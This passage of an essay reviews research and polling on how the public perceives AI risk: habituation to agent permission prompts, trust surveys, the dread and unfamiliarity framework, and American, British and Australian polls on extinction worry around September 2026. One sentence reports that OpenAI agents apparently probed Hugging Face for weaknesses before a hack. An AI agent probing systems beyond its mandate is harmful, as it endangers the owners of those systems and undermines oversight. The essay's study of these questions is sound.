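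This resembles habituation, which Anthropic's engineers had already described as "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the people who clicked fastest, which would explain part of the fall. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

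Users still exercised some judgement. When the agent presented a plan for a whole piece of work, they rejected it 39% of the time. They may have rejected plans because they disliked them rather than because the plans were dangerous, but they were evidently reading them. Users seem to pay more attention when the agent asks rarely, about something that matters, than when it asks constantly. So a user who approves every command by hand may be supervising less than one who reads the plan and lets the commands run without approval.

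### Does use create trust, or does trust lead to use?

Trust in AI rose during the first years of chatbots. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Americans a month in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. They asked people to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and collected nearly 12,000 usable answers. People most often compared AI to a tool, a brain or a search engine. Only 0.5% compared it to a thief.

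The researchers used language models to score these metaphors. They counted a metaphor as human-like if "he" or "she" fitted it better than "it". They measured warmth and competence by how close the metaphor's meaning was to lists of words for qualities such as kindness or skill. Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. Metaphors describing AI as a teacher, friend or assistant became more common, while those describing it as a computer or search engine became less common.

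Separate questions measured trust, on a five-point scale, and willingness to adopt AI, on a seven-point scale. The trust questions asked whether AI would be accurate, safe and good for most people. The willingness questions included whether people would depend on its decisions or share their feelings with it. After allowing for age, gender, ethnicity and familiarity with AI tools, trust rose by about 0.16 points from the first month to the last and willingness by about 0.35. These modest increases don't look like a simple response to a good record, because the metaphors people used for AI implied less competence over the same period.

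Seeing AI as a friend might make people check it less, but the metaphor study didn't observe whether people checked it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like features cause cognitive surrender either. The researchers describe the metaphor study's sample as nationally representative, but it was younger than the national population, with fewer than 3% of respondents aged 65 or older in a typical month.

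Between people at the two ends of the scale of AI use, trust differed by about 1.5 points and willingness by about 2.7, much more than either changed over time. Use may have made people trust AI, or people who already trusted it may have chosen to use it. Cheng and colleagues questioned different people each month, so they could show change in the public but not in any individual, and they say their data can't establish causes.

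Following the same people over time would show whether their trust rose before or after they began using AI, but a new job or a better chatbot might still increase both trust and use. The surest method is to offer free access to a random half of a group, then plant errors some months later and see who catches them. Comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't avoids the bias that arises if trusting people are more likely to choose to use AI. Suppose the offer raised regular use from 30% to 60% and lowered the proportion of errors caught from 50% to 44%. If the offer affected checking only by increasing use, the 6-point drop came from the extra 30% of people who became users, so use lowered their detection rate by 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 points.

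Jones and colleagues also randomly assigned whether each student used a reliable chatbot and whether they got feedback. Their results therefore show what causes reliance, but only over five conversations in one sitting. Anthropic's usage data cover months of real work, but without random assignment.

### Why do worried people go on using AI?

In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) compared what students worry about with what they would accept. They surveyed 139 people between November 2024 and February 2025, mostly graduate students of computing or data science at one American university. Respondents rated their concern, from 1 to 5, about 12 named risks, including privacy, bias and autonomous weapons. They then read descriptions of ten uses of AI that didn't name the risks, and rated how risky each use was and how willing they would be to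 adopt it.

Respondents' concern about the named risks averaged 3.70, but they rated the ten uses of AI at an average of only 2.98 for risk and 3.40 for willingness to adopt them. Privacy scored 3.98 as a named risk, while a smart-home assistant that learns its user's habits scored 3.14. Students of computing and data science worried more about the named risks than other students did, but were also more willing to adopt the technology. Yu and colleagues call this "risk underappreciation" and suggest that expertise may make people overconfident.

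The data can also be read more charitably. A student can be very concerned about privacy in general, thinking of governments and data brokers, and reasonably judge that one smart speaker poses a moderate risk. The students' willingness to adopt each use also closely matched how risky they thought it was. They were least willing to adopt drones for responding to threats, which they rated riskiest, and most willing to adopt teaching software and a personal assistant, which they rated safest. Across the ten uses, the correlation between average risk and average willingness is about −0.96. Averages can hide a lot of individual inconsistency, but these don't suggest that the students ignored the risks they saw.

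Habit is a good explanation for why people approve the fiftieth permission request without reading it, but a poor one for why they start using a new tool. It also can't explain the students' answers about products that many of them may never have used.

The real benefit of using chatbots explains more. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. If the chatbot is right a fraction *r* of the time, the average gain is 25*r* − 15(1 − *r*), which is positive whenever *r* is above 37.5%. Good chatbots are right far more often than that on such questions, so people gain by using them even if they check as little as the participants did. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, so it would be the wrong guide for someone choosing a dose of medicine. People may also still be complacent,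 since they would do even better if they checked the chatbot's answers.

Some people have little choice about using AI. Their employer may have built it into the job, or they may be students who fear falling behind classmates who use it. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues asked whether people could realistically refuse, so their figures can't show how common this is. People may also use a setting only because it is the default. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual plans have started with automatic checks in place of manual approval, unless the user had already chosen another setting. A further rise in automatic approval would therefore be weaker evidence about trust than the earlier rise was.

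People who fear a catastrophe from AI may also keep using it because they think, usually rightly, that giving it up would not prevent one. The student survey didn't ask about extinction or loss of control, so it can't show how many people reason this way. A better survey would ask users whether they support collective measures, as well as about their own habits. Someone who thinks it is pointless to give up AI on their own might still support strict regulation of AI companies, whereas someone who has stopped caring about the danger would have little reason to do either.

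## How do people judge how dangerous AI is?

Whether people want strict rules for AI depends partly on how dangerous they think it is. Unlike Price, most people don't judge danger by expected loss. In the 1970s, when the public feared nuclear power much more than engineers thought it should, psychologists began to study how people judge danger.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Some people rated only the risks and others only the benefits. Each person gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so something twice as risky got a 20. Everyone then said how much safer each item would have to be before its risk was acceptable.

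Finally, they rated every item on nine seven-point scales. The scales covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, and whether skill can avert it. They also covered how new the risk is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread, and how likely an accident is to be fatal.

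Many of these ratings rose and fell together. Hazards that seemed likely to kill also tended to seem catastrophic and dreadful, and new hazards tended to seem poorly understood. Factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces a group of related ratings with a single score, reduced the nine scales to two, dread and unfamiliarity. This psychometric approach to risk lets researchers plot each hazard on a map with two axes. Slovic reported in 1987 that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted it strictly regulated, and that unfamiliarity mattered less. Experts' judgements followed the number of deaths a year much more closely than the public's did.

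Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. Participants ranked the 30 risks in much the same order as people had in 1978 (the correlation was 0.83). On average, they thought the hazards were older and better understood than people had in 1978, as one would expect after 35 years. But average dread barely changed, from 2.85 to 2.84 on the seven-point scale. Nuclear power was still the most dreaded item, at 5.28.

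A hazard can therefore become familiar without becoming less dreadful, which makes it harder to extend Huxley's remark to dangers. Still, people had become more accepting in another way. They judged items too risky half the time in 1978, but only about a quarter of the time in 2013. The later group also no longer wanted the biggest reductions in the risks they rated highest. They rated handguns the riskiest item but, on average, found that level of risk about acceptable. The change can't be put down to habit alone, because some of the hazards had become less deadly, and the liberal civic group in Oregon surveyed in 1978 may have been stricter than the online workers from all over the country surveyed in 2013.

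The two-factor map is also a simplification. *Public health crisis as a stress test* examined American views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. For half of these, people's ratings of control and of involuntary exposure formed a third factor.

### Where does AI belong on the map?

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) describes AI as typically new and hard to control, which would put it near nuclear power in how people perceive its risk. That description fits a loss of control over AI much better than it fits chatbots, which many people now use every day and can close whenever they like. Nobody has lived through a loss of control, which would by definition be uncontrollable and could kill large numbers of people.

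German data show how differently people rate the two. *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,100 people chosen to resemble the national population. Each person read 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years, and rated each for likelihood, risk, usefulness, and how positive or negative it was overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral.

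| In ten years, AI… | Expected | Risky | Useful | Positive overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | 39 | 2 | 29 | 18 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 21 | 32 | 16 |
| independently writes news | 56 | 50 | −4 | −23 |
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 | −24 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |

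Respondents rated AI as a helper almost neutral for risk. They rated AI beyond human control as very risky and thought it slightly more likely than not to happen. The survey didn't measure dread or novelty, so we can only infer that people see the helper as a familiar hazard that they don't dread, and loss of control as an unfamiliar one that they do. Their views on regulation support that inference. As the main aim of AI governance, 45% chose human control and supervision, while 13% chose transparency, the next most common answer.

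Oddly, people gave the destruction of humanity a lower risk score than AI that writes the news. People's doubt that it will happen may not be the reason, since across all 71 statements there was no significant link between how likely people thought something was and how risky they rated it. Quick answering may be part of the reason. Each person gave five ratings for each of 15 statements, and the median person finished the whole questionnaire in under ten minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds per rating. The score of 42 for extinction is a first reaction and shouldn't be read as a considered view.

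Better evidence is scarce. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on attitudes to AI and found that hardly any of the empirical studies covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Researchers know much more about how people judge AI in hospitals and classrooms than about how they judge the systems that worry Price.

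### Why useful things seem safer

People who think a technology is risky usually think it is less useful too, even though the riskiest technologies in use may be the most beneficial, since people would otherwise have given them up. Slovic and others explain this pattern by the affect heuristic, in which people let a general good or bad feeling about a thing influence both judgements. In experiments published in 2000, telling people that a technology had large benefits tended to lower their estimate of its risks, although they had learned nothing new about the risks.

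The same pattern appears in judgements of AI. In their 2024 preprint, Brauner and colleagues report a correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit of −0.52 across the 71 statements and −0.64 across individuals. Gabbiadini and colleagues (2024) likewise found that people's views of AI's social risk and social value were inversely related.

Feelings aren't the only possible reason. Many of the German statements describe harms, and crime is both dangerous and useless to its victims however one feels about computers. It may also matter who does the rating. Neither the 1978 study nor its replication found a clear relationship between risk and benefit, and in both, different people rated the two and the instructions told them to ignore the other. A feeling can spill over from one answer to the next only if the same person gives both. (The two studies also covered mostly long-established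 technologies, so the comparison with AI isn't clean.)

Brauner and colleagues then asked how risk and benefit combine. Their regression, which fits the best weights for predicting one rating from others, gives roughly

overall judgement = 1 − 0.49 × risk + 0.67 × benefit,

if we leave out a small interaction term that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For AI beyond human control, the formula gives 1 − 0.49 × 57 + 0.67 × (−24), or about −43, close to the actual −46. Over all the statements it accounted for 96.5% of the variation in overall judgement. How likely people thought each development was had no significant relation to how they judged it.

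The 96.5% is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers were predicting averages, in which individual differences cancel out, and because "useful" and "positive" are fairly similar questions. The regression also doesn't show that people weigh risk against benefit before reaching an overall judgment. If the affect heuristic is right, they may start with the overall judgment and adjust their ratings of risk and benefit to fit it.

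Benefit still has the larger weight in the formula. If people found AI 20 points more useful and no less risky, their overall judgement would rise by about 13 points. The formula is based on comparing statements, not on following people over time, but it suggests how the public could come to view AI more favourably without thinking it any safer. A poll that asked only whether AI was good or bad would not show whether opinion had improved because people saw more benefit or because they saw less risk.

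### Memorable examples, trust and the news

People also judge a danger by how easily they can think of examples. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this shortcut the availability heuristic in 1973. It leads people to overestimate deaths from tornadoes, which make the news, and to underestimate deaths from diabetes, which seldom do.

Among the 71 German statements, criminal misuse ranked highest for risk, and stories of fraud with fake voices and faces are easy to remember. In the survey data that Rafe and colleagues analysed, Americans who were extremely alarmed about AI had a 94% probability of being "extremely concerned" about impersonation, compared with 74% for job losses. Both results fit the availability heuristic, but neither tests it, because AI fraud is also a real and growing problem. The only examples of loss of control that people can remember are fictional.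 In a British study from 2019 that Brauner and colleagues describe, a quarter of people associated AI mainly with robots. Films can make a danger vivid while also making it seem fictional.

When people can't assess a technology themselves, they may judge the people in charge of it instead. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for particular tasks, lists trust, familiarity and privacy as key influences on perceived risk. Biały and colleagues note that trust in a diagnostic program may come from trust in the health system that uses it. Brauner and colleagues mention a study of Chinese social media posts about medical AI, in which critics mainly cited immature technology and distrust of the companies behind it.

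Trust doesn't explain everything that researchers attribute to it. Rafe and colleagues compared the views of groups of Americans on whether AI or people would drive better. The most alarmed group was less sceptical of AI drivers than a moderately concerned group, and the researchers concluded that trust mattered more than concern here. But in the same study, the most alarmed group had a 79% probability of distrusting AI with important decisions, against 46% in the moderately concerned group. If distrust were the explanation, the most alarmed group should have been more sceptical of AI drivers.

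Other people also influence how large a danger seems. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern. In their account, news outlets, officials, campaigners and friends choose what to stress or leave out when they pass on information about a hazard, so they can play the danger down as well as up. The public reaction may then do damage of its own, for example when shoppers avoid a product or a government bans it.

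Brauner and colleagues summarise several studies of AI in the news. One found that headlines became more frequent and more negative after the release of ChatGPT, with regional newspapers contributing most to the change. Another compared 57 Chinese and American newspaper articles about the match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and found that the Chinese articles more often portrayed the program as unthreatening. These studies measured what journalists wrote, but amplification also depends on how the public responds. A survey in China came closer to measuring that response. It found that people who followed the media more saw more benefits in AI, but their media use was not linked to the risks they saw. The survey can't show whether the coverage persuaded people or whether those already enthusiastic about AI read more of it.

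Attention to one danger doesn't have to reduce attention to another. In an experiment the University of Zurich described in 2025, people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI remained just as alert to its present harms.

### Do averages hide different kinds of people?

An average level of concern could come from a population in which everyone is mildly worried, or from one in which half are terrified and half are indifferent. Rafe and colleagues used an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 adults to try to find out which better describes Americans. Respondents answered six questions about how concerned they were about bias, impersonation, misuse of personal data, inaccurate information, job losses and the loss of human connection. They answered three more about whether they were excited or concerned about AI in general, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether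 regulation went far enough.

The researchers used latent class analysis, which assumes that the population is a mixture of a few types of people. Each type has its own probability of giving each answer, and once we know someone's type, knowing one of their answers doesn't help us predict the others. The software searches for the type sizes and answer probabilities that best fit the data.

The researchers settled on four types of people. The largest group, the Concerned Pragmatists (43%), were mostly "very concerned" about each danger. The Extreme Alarm group (29%) were "extremely concerned" about nearly everything. The Moderate Skeptics (18%) were "somewhat concerned", and the AI Ambivalent (11%) gave scattered answers and expressed more trust and excitement than the other groups.

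This is good evidence that there is no large indifferent group behind the American average, but weaker evidence that people fall into distinct types. "Somewhat", "very" and "extremely" concerned are neighbouring steps on one scale, so three of the four types could be slices of a continuous range. The statistics also suggest this. The fit kept improving up to seven types, the most the researchers tried. They chose four partly because the gains were shrinking and a five-type model would have included a group of only 1.5%. Even with four types, 26 of the 36 pairs of questions were still related within types, although the model assumes they won't be.

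The alarmed group also gave the most severe ratings to speeding, drunk driving and drivers using their phones. Rafe and colleagues think a person's general outlook shapes how they see all sorts of hazards, as the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1982. That may be right, but some people also tend to choose the strongest answer whatever the question. If that is part of the explanation, some of the extreme ratings of AI reflect this habit rather than alarm about AI.

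Demographics did little to predict people's type. The clearest difference was by gender, with men having about twice the odds that women had of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists (odds ratio 1.96). In Germany, by contrast, gender had no significant effect on perceived risk or benefit. Women there were slightly more negative overall, but that difference disappeared once Brauner and colleagues controlled for how ready people felt to use technology and AI.

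Age mattered differently in the two countries. Older Germans saw more risk and less benefit in AI. Americans over 65 were less likely than those aged 30 to 49 to be in either the least worried or the most worried group.

Richer Americans were a little less likely to be relaxed about AI. The odds of being Ambivalent fell by about 5% with each step up a nine-step income scale, so they were about a third lower at the top than at the bottom. This is evidence against the idea that the people who worry about AI are mainly those who fear losing low-paid jobs.

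Political differences were small and somewhat contradictory. Republicans had 20% higher odds than Democrats of being in the Extreme Alarm group, but each step towards conservatism on a five-step scale lowered those odds by 10%, so a very conservative Republican would have slightly lower odds of extreme alarm than a very liberal Democrat. An older study, *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021), linked conservatism to greater resistance to AI making decisions with serious consequences, and suggested that dread might widen the political gap. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was still not a polarised issue, although the parties differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. If politicians begin to argue about who should control AI, that difference in trust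 could lead the parties to disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### Does worry come from ignorance?

People who think the public worries too much about AI often say the public doesn't understand it. In *Are the robots taking over?*, Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) call a lack of education about AI one of the greatest causes of concern about existential risk, and recommend teaching people what AI can and can't do. They argue for this explanation but don't test it. They cite a survey in which regular users of generative AI were almost twice as likely as non-users to be optimistic about it, but optimists may have been quicker to start using it.

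Their case begins from the premise that the danger is small. As evidence, they quote estimates that AI has a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction according to superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions, and a 3% chance according to AI experts. Those are strange numbers to find reassuring. A chance of 0.38% is about 1 in 260, nearly forty times the limit of 1 in 10,000 that was already generous by Price's standards. And the AI experts gave an estimate about eight times as high as the superforecasters, most of whom don't specialise in AI. If ignorance of AI were the main source of worry, the experts should have been the calmer group. (The comparison doesn't show that knowledge causes worry either, since people who already feared AI may have been more likely to study it or to take part.)

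The German survey gives the ignorance theory some support. People who scored higher on "AI readiness" saw less risk in AI (a correlation of −0.18) and more benefit (0.27). Readiness accounted for about 3% of the differences in perceived risk. After Brauner and colleagues allowed for age, gender and attitudes to technology, the coefficients fell to −0.10 for risk and 0.19 for benefit. However, the readiness scale only partly measures knowledge, because it mixes understanding of AI with confidence in using it. The researchers adapted it from a questionnaire in which medical students rate themselves, so someone who is overconfident would score well.

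Other evidence goes against the theory. Education did not significantly affect which of the four American types people belonged to. The computing and data science students in Yu and colleagues' survey were more worried about AI than the others, but also more willing to use it. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found that experts and the public differed widely in their enthusiasm for AI, but both groups wanted more personal control over it and worried that governments would regulate it too little.

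These findings conflict less once we separate people's overall view of AI from their view of particular dangers. People who know AI well, or feel that they do, tend to see more good in it. Perceived benefit weighs heavily in an overall judgement, so these people tend to view AI more favourably. But they don't necessarily think each danger is smaller, and they may have heard of more dangers. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same well-informed people if one asked "Are you excited about AI?" and the other asked "How concerned are you about bias?"

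What people know about AI also matters. Someone can learn how a chatbot predicts the next word, and use it skilfully at work, without hearing the argument that a much more capable system might escape human control. Not knowing that argument would make people calmer, while hearing it could make them more worried or, if they found it weak, leave their level of worry unchanged. To settle how knowledge affects perceived risk, researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen half of a group about AI, test what they had learned instead of asking how much they felt they knew, and measure perceived risk and perceived benefit separately.

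## How worried is the public about AI, and how much does the worry matter to it?

If people got used to the dangers of AI as quickly as they get used to gadgets, worry should have faded as chatbots became ordinary. To test this, pollsters have to ask the same question year after year, but most surveys about AI measure opinion only once, according to the research site Our World in Data.

### Has American worry faded since 2021?

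The best series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% in the summer of 2023 and then hardly moved, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Excitement fell over the same years. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026, when only 9% were mainly excited.

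The jump followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first big round of public warnings, including an open letter in March 2023 that asked companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Three years later, many people were using chatbots, and the worry had not faded.

That is weak evidence against extending Huxley's remark to the dangers of AI. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, so if both feelings faded together, the answers might stay the same. The question also has no option for people who no longer feel much about AI either way. New worries may also have replaced old ones. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly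 wary of AI* also describes growing worry about jobs, and reports that concern among young adults was still rising in June 2026.

The steady average also hides a shift between the parties. Republicans used to be more worried than Democrats, but the gap had closed by June 2025. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were then more concerned than excited. A year later, Roser notes, the figures were 49% and 56%.

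Liberals and conservatives have moved further apart in how much they worry about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%.

Habituation can't explain this difference, because liberals and conservatives have had the same chatbots for the same length of time. Liberals became much more worried over that period, and conservatives did not become calmer. Politics is a likelier explanation, since President Trump has championed AI and liberals tend to distrust what he supports, but the YouGov figures can't confirm it. They do show that the University of Wisconsin–Madison's October 2025 finding that Americans were not yet polarised over AI needs qualifying.

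### How much depends on the wording?

Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. All five used random samples, and in all five more people were negative about AI than positive.

The share of Americans who were positive about AI varied widely between polls. In Pew's survey, 9% were positive and 37% took the middle answer. Gallup also found 9% positive. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, 34% said more good and 55% said more harm. Part of the difference comes from offering a middle answer, and part from asking about different things, since a person may find AI useful at home and still dislike its effect on the country.

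Strong feelings about AI are mostly negative. In October 2026, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about AI's effect on society, and 17% called it "extremely bad" while 2% called it "extremely good". But many people feel wary rather than alarmed. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans how they felt about advances in AI and let them choose any number of words, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical".

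Roser left out polls of opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to a random sample and got 3%. Some people who sign up for surveys evidently click without reading, which matters most when a question is about an extreme belief that few people hold. YouGov also relies on people who have joined its panel, so changes in its figures are more trustworthy than the figures themselves. Careless clicking would have inflated both the 2023 and 2026 figures for liberals, so it can't easily explain a rise of 19 points.

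### Worry in Britain and Australia

Australians have grown more worried about AI while Pew's American figure has stayed flat. The Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Sydney, asks them whether AI's potential benefits outweigh its potential risks or the reverse. The share who thought the risks were greater rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, according to the institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026).

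Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a text-message survey of 3,543 people. Of those surveyed, 65% thought AI created more problems than it solved, up eight points since 2023. A quarter thought it posed a risk of human extinction within twenty years, up from a fifth.

In Britain, King's College London surveyed 2,000 people in April 2026. Almost half (48%) said they would rather avoid technologies based on AI, 41% said they were afraid of AI, and 24% thought it was positive for humanity. In a YouGov survey of 1,287 British adults, 75% said they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, including 29% who were very concerned.

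These are all rich, English-speaking countries. International surveys have generally found people in China and several other Asian countries more enthusiastic about AI, so the trend in Australia and the United States may not hold for most of the world.

### What did the warnings of September 2026 change?

In September 2026, people inside the AI companies gave the public unusually stark warnings. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) recounts his claim that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, personally put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models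 to be low-risk.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published a long essay urging the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. President Trump dismissed the warnings about extinction. He opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

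Researchers call an event like this a natural experiment. Nobody planned it as a study, but it exposed a whole country to a message within a few days, so a change in opinion between August and late September might be due to the message. Pollsters began surveying people almost immediately.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 American adults, conducted online for *Politico* by the London firm Public First on September 13–15. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, with 17% calling this almost certain, 20% calling the risk significant and 26% calling it moderate. Another 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. Among people who voted in 2024, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk.

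On September 18, CBS News reported in *Will AI harm humans?* that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow the development of AI but not to stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September 24–28 poll of 2,140 randomly chosen adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

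In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 30, 2026, 73% of American adults said they were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet in the *Politico* poll, about half thought that leaders who warned of extinction meant what they said, while 26% thought it was marketing. People tend to doubt a seller who praises a product more than one who says it might kill them, which helps explain how leaders could be widely distrusted but still seem sincere in their warnings.

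The questions behind the 63% in mid-September and the 73% at the end of the month were too different for the two figures to show that fear was spreading, as a comparison with some other polls makes clear.

| Poll | What people had to judge | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Roy Morgan, Australia, October 2025 | AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years | 25% |
| YouGov, United States, March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
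| *Politico*, United States, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, United States, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| YouGov, Britain | Concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity | 75% |

The countries, dates and methods also differ, but it makes sense that more people agree when a question asks what could happen eventually than when it sets a deadline or says that the disaster *will* happen. The 41% is also odd because everyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that some technology will. More people may express the narrower fear because the word "AI" brings a particular story to mind, an example of the availability heuristic.

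The fairest comparison across September 2026 uses the question about AI's effect on everyday life that Quinnipiac had also asked in March. The share expecting more harm than good went from 55% to 53%, and the share expecting more good stayed at 34%. This is no sign of change, because two polls the size of the March one, which had 1,397 respondents, would have to differ by nearly four points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

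The warnings may still have persuaded people, because Coxon and Hubinger were talking about a catastrophe, and someone could come to believe them without expecting their own daily life to get worse. In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, people likewise rated AI as a helper very differently from AI beyond human control. The Quinnipiac result rules out a large general turn against AI. Fear of extinction may well have risen, but we can't tell by how much from the 63% and the 73% without knowing what the same people would have said in August.

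Even after the warnings, 52% of respondents told Quinnipiac they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

Other news that week makes the experiment harder to interpret. The Express Tribune also reported that OpenAI agents had probed Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, for weaknesses two months before a major hack. Anyone who became more worried may have been reacting to that news rather than to the resignations and essays. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its findings to that week's warnings, but the increase in worry it found by September may have begun earlier.

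### Did attention fade afterwards?

Huxley's remark suggests that the alarm of September 2026 should have worn off within months, or even days. Ipsos's October poll can't test this, because Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society, not whether it might end humanity. Testing it properly would mean asking a new random sample Quinnipiac's survival question every month or two, with the same wording and method.

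Search and news figures would also help, though they measure attention rather than belief. In the Twitter study of unusual weather, people stopped remarking on temperatures that still worsened their mood. If searches for "AI extinction" collapsed by December while the 73% held steady, people would have stopped looking the subject up without becoming less worried.

Even if both the public's worry about AI and the importance people give that worry fell, there would be two possible explanations. People might have got used to the warnings, or an election and a war might have distracted them. A second round of similar warnings could help show which, because it should cause less alarm than the first if people had got used to the warnings, and about as much if they had only been distracted.

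Worry about AI rose by 14 points in Pew's surveys after ChatGPT's release and the warnings of spring 2023, and it was still at the higher level three years later. Pew asked about AI in daily life, and other things also kept people worried, so the results don't show that fear of extinction would last too. But they do suggest that a rise in public concern about AI doesn't have to fade.

### Why do so few people name AI first?

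None of this measures how much AI matters to people compared with everything else. To find that out, pollsters ask open questions, in which people have to think of an issue themselves.

Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, asked 2,779 registered voters in July which one issue they most wanted to hear candidates for Congress talk about. Economic issues came first with 29%, and about half of those voters mentioned the cost of living. Government ethics and reform had 9%, immigration 7%, healthcare 5%, and foreign policy and Trump 4% each. AI had less than 4%, the smallest share listed.

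That was before the warnings, but they don't seem to have changed voters' top priorities. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026), published on October 29, put the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran at the top. Senior congressional staff had expected as much in April, when Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them to pick the three issues that would matter most to voters. Inflation got 93%, and AI and data centers together got 6%.

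A single British survey shows the same contrast. In June 2026 the ONS, Britain's official statistics agency, found that people most often named the cost of living (88%), the National Health Service (78%) and the economy (70%) as important issues facing the country. When the ONS asked what harm AI might do, 81% said AI would make it hard to tell whether news was fake.

The finding that 73% of people are concerned is consistent with hardly anyone naming the issue first, because an open question that accepts one answer counts only each person's top issue. If every voter in America ranked AI second, just below prices or healthcare, nobody would name it even though they were all worried about it. People are also reminded of prices whenever they shop, while most encounter the danger of extinction only in the news.

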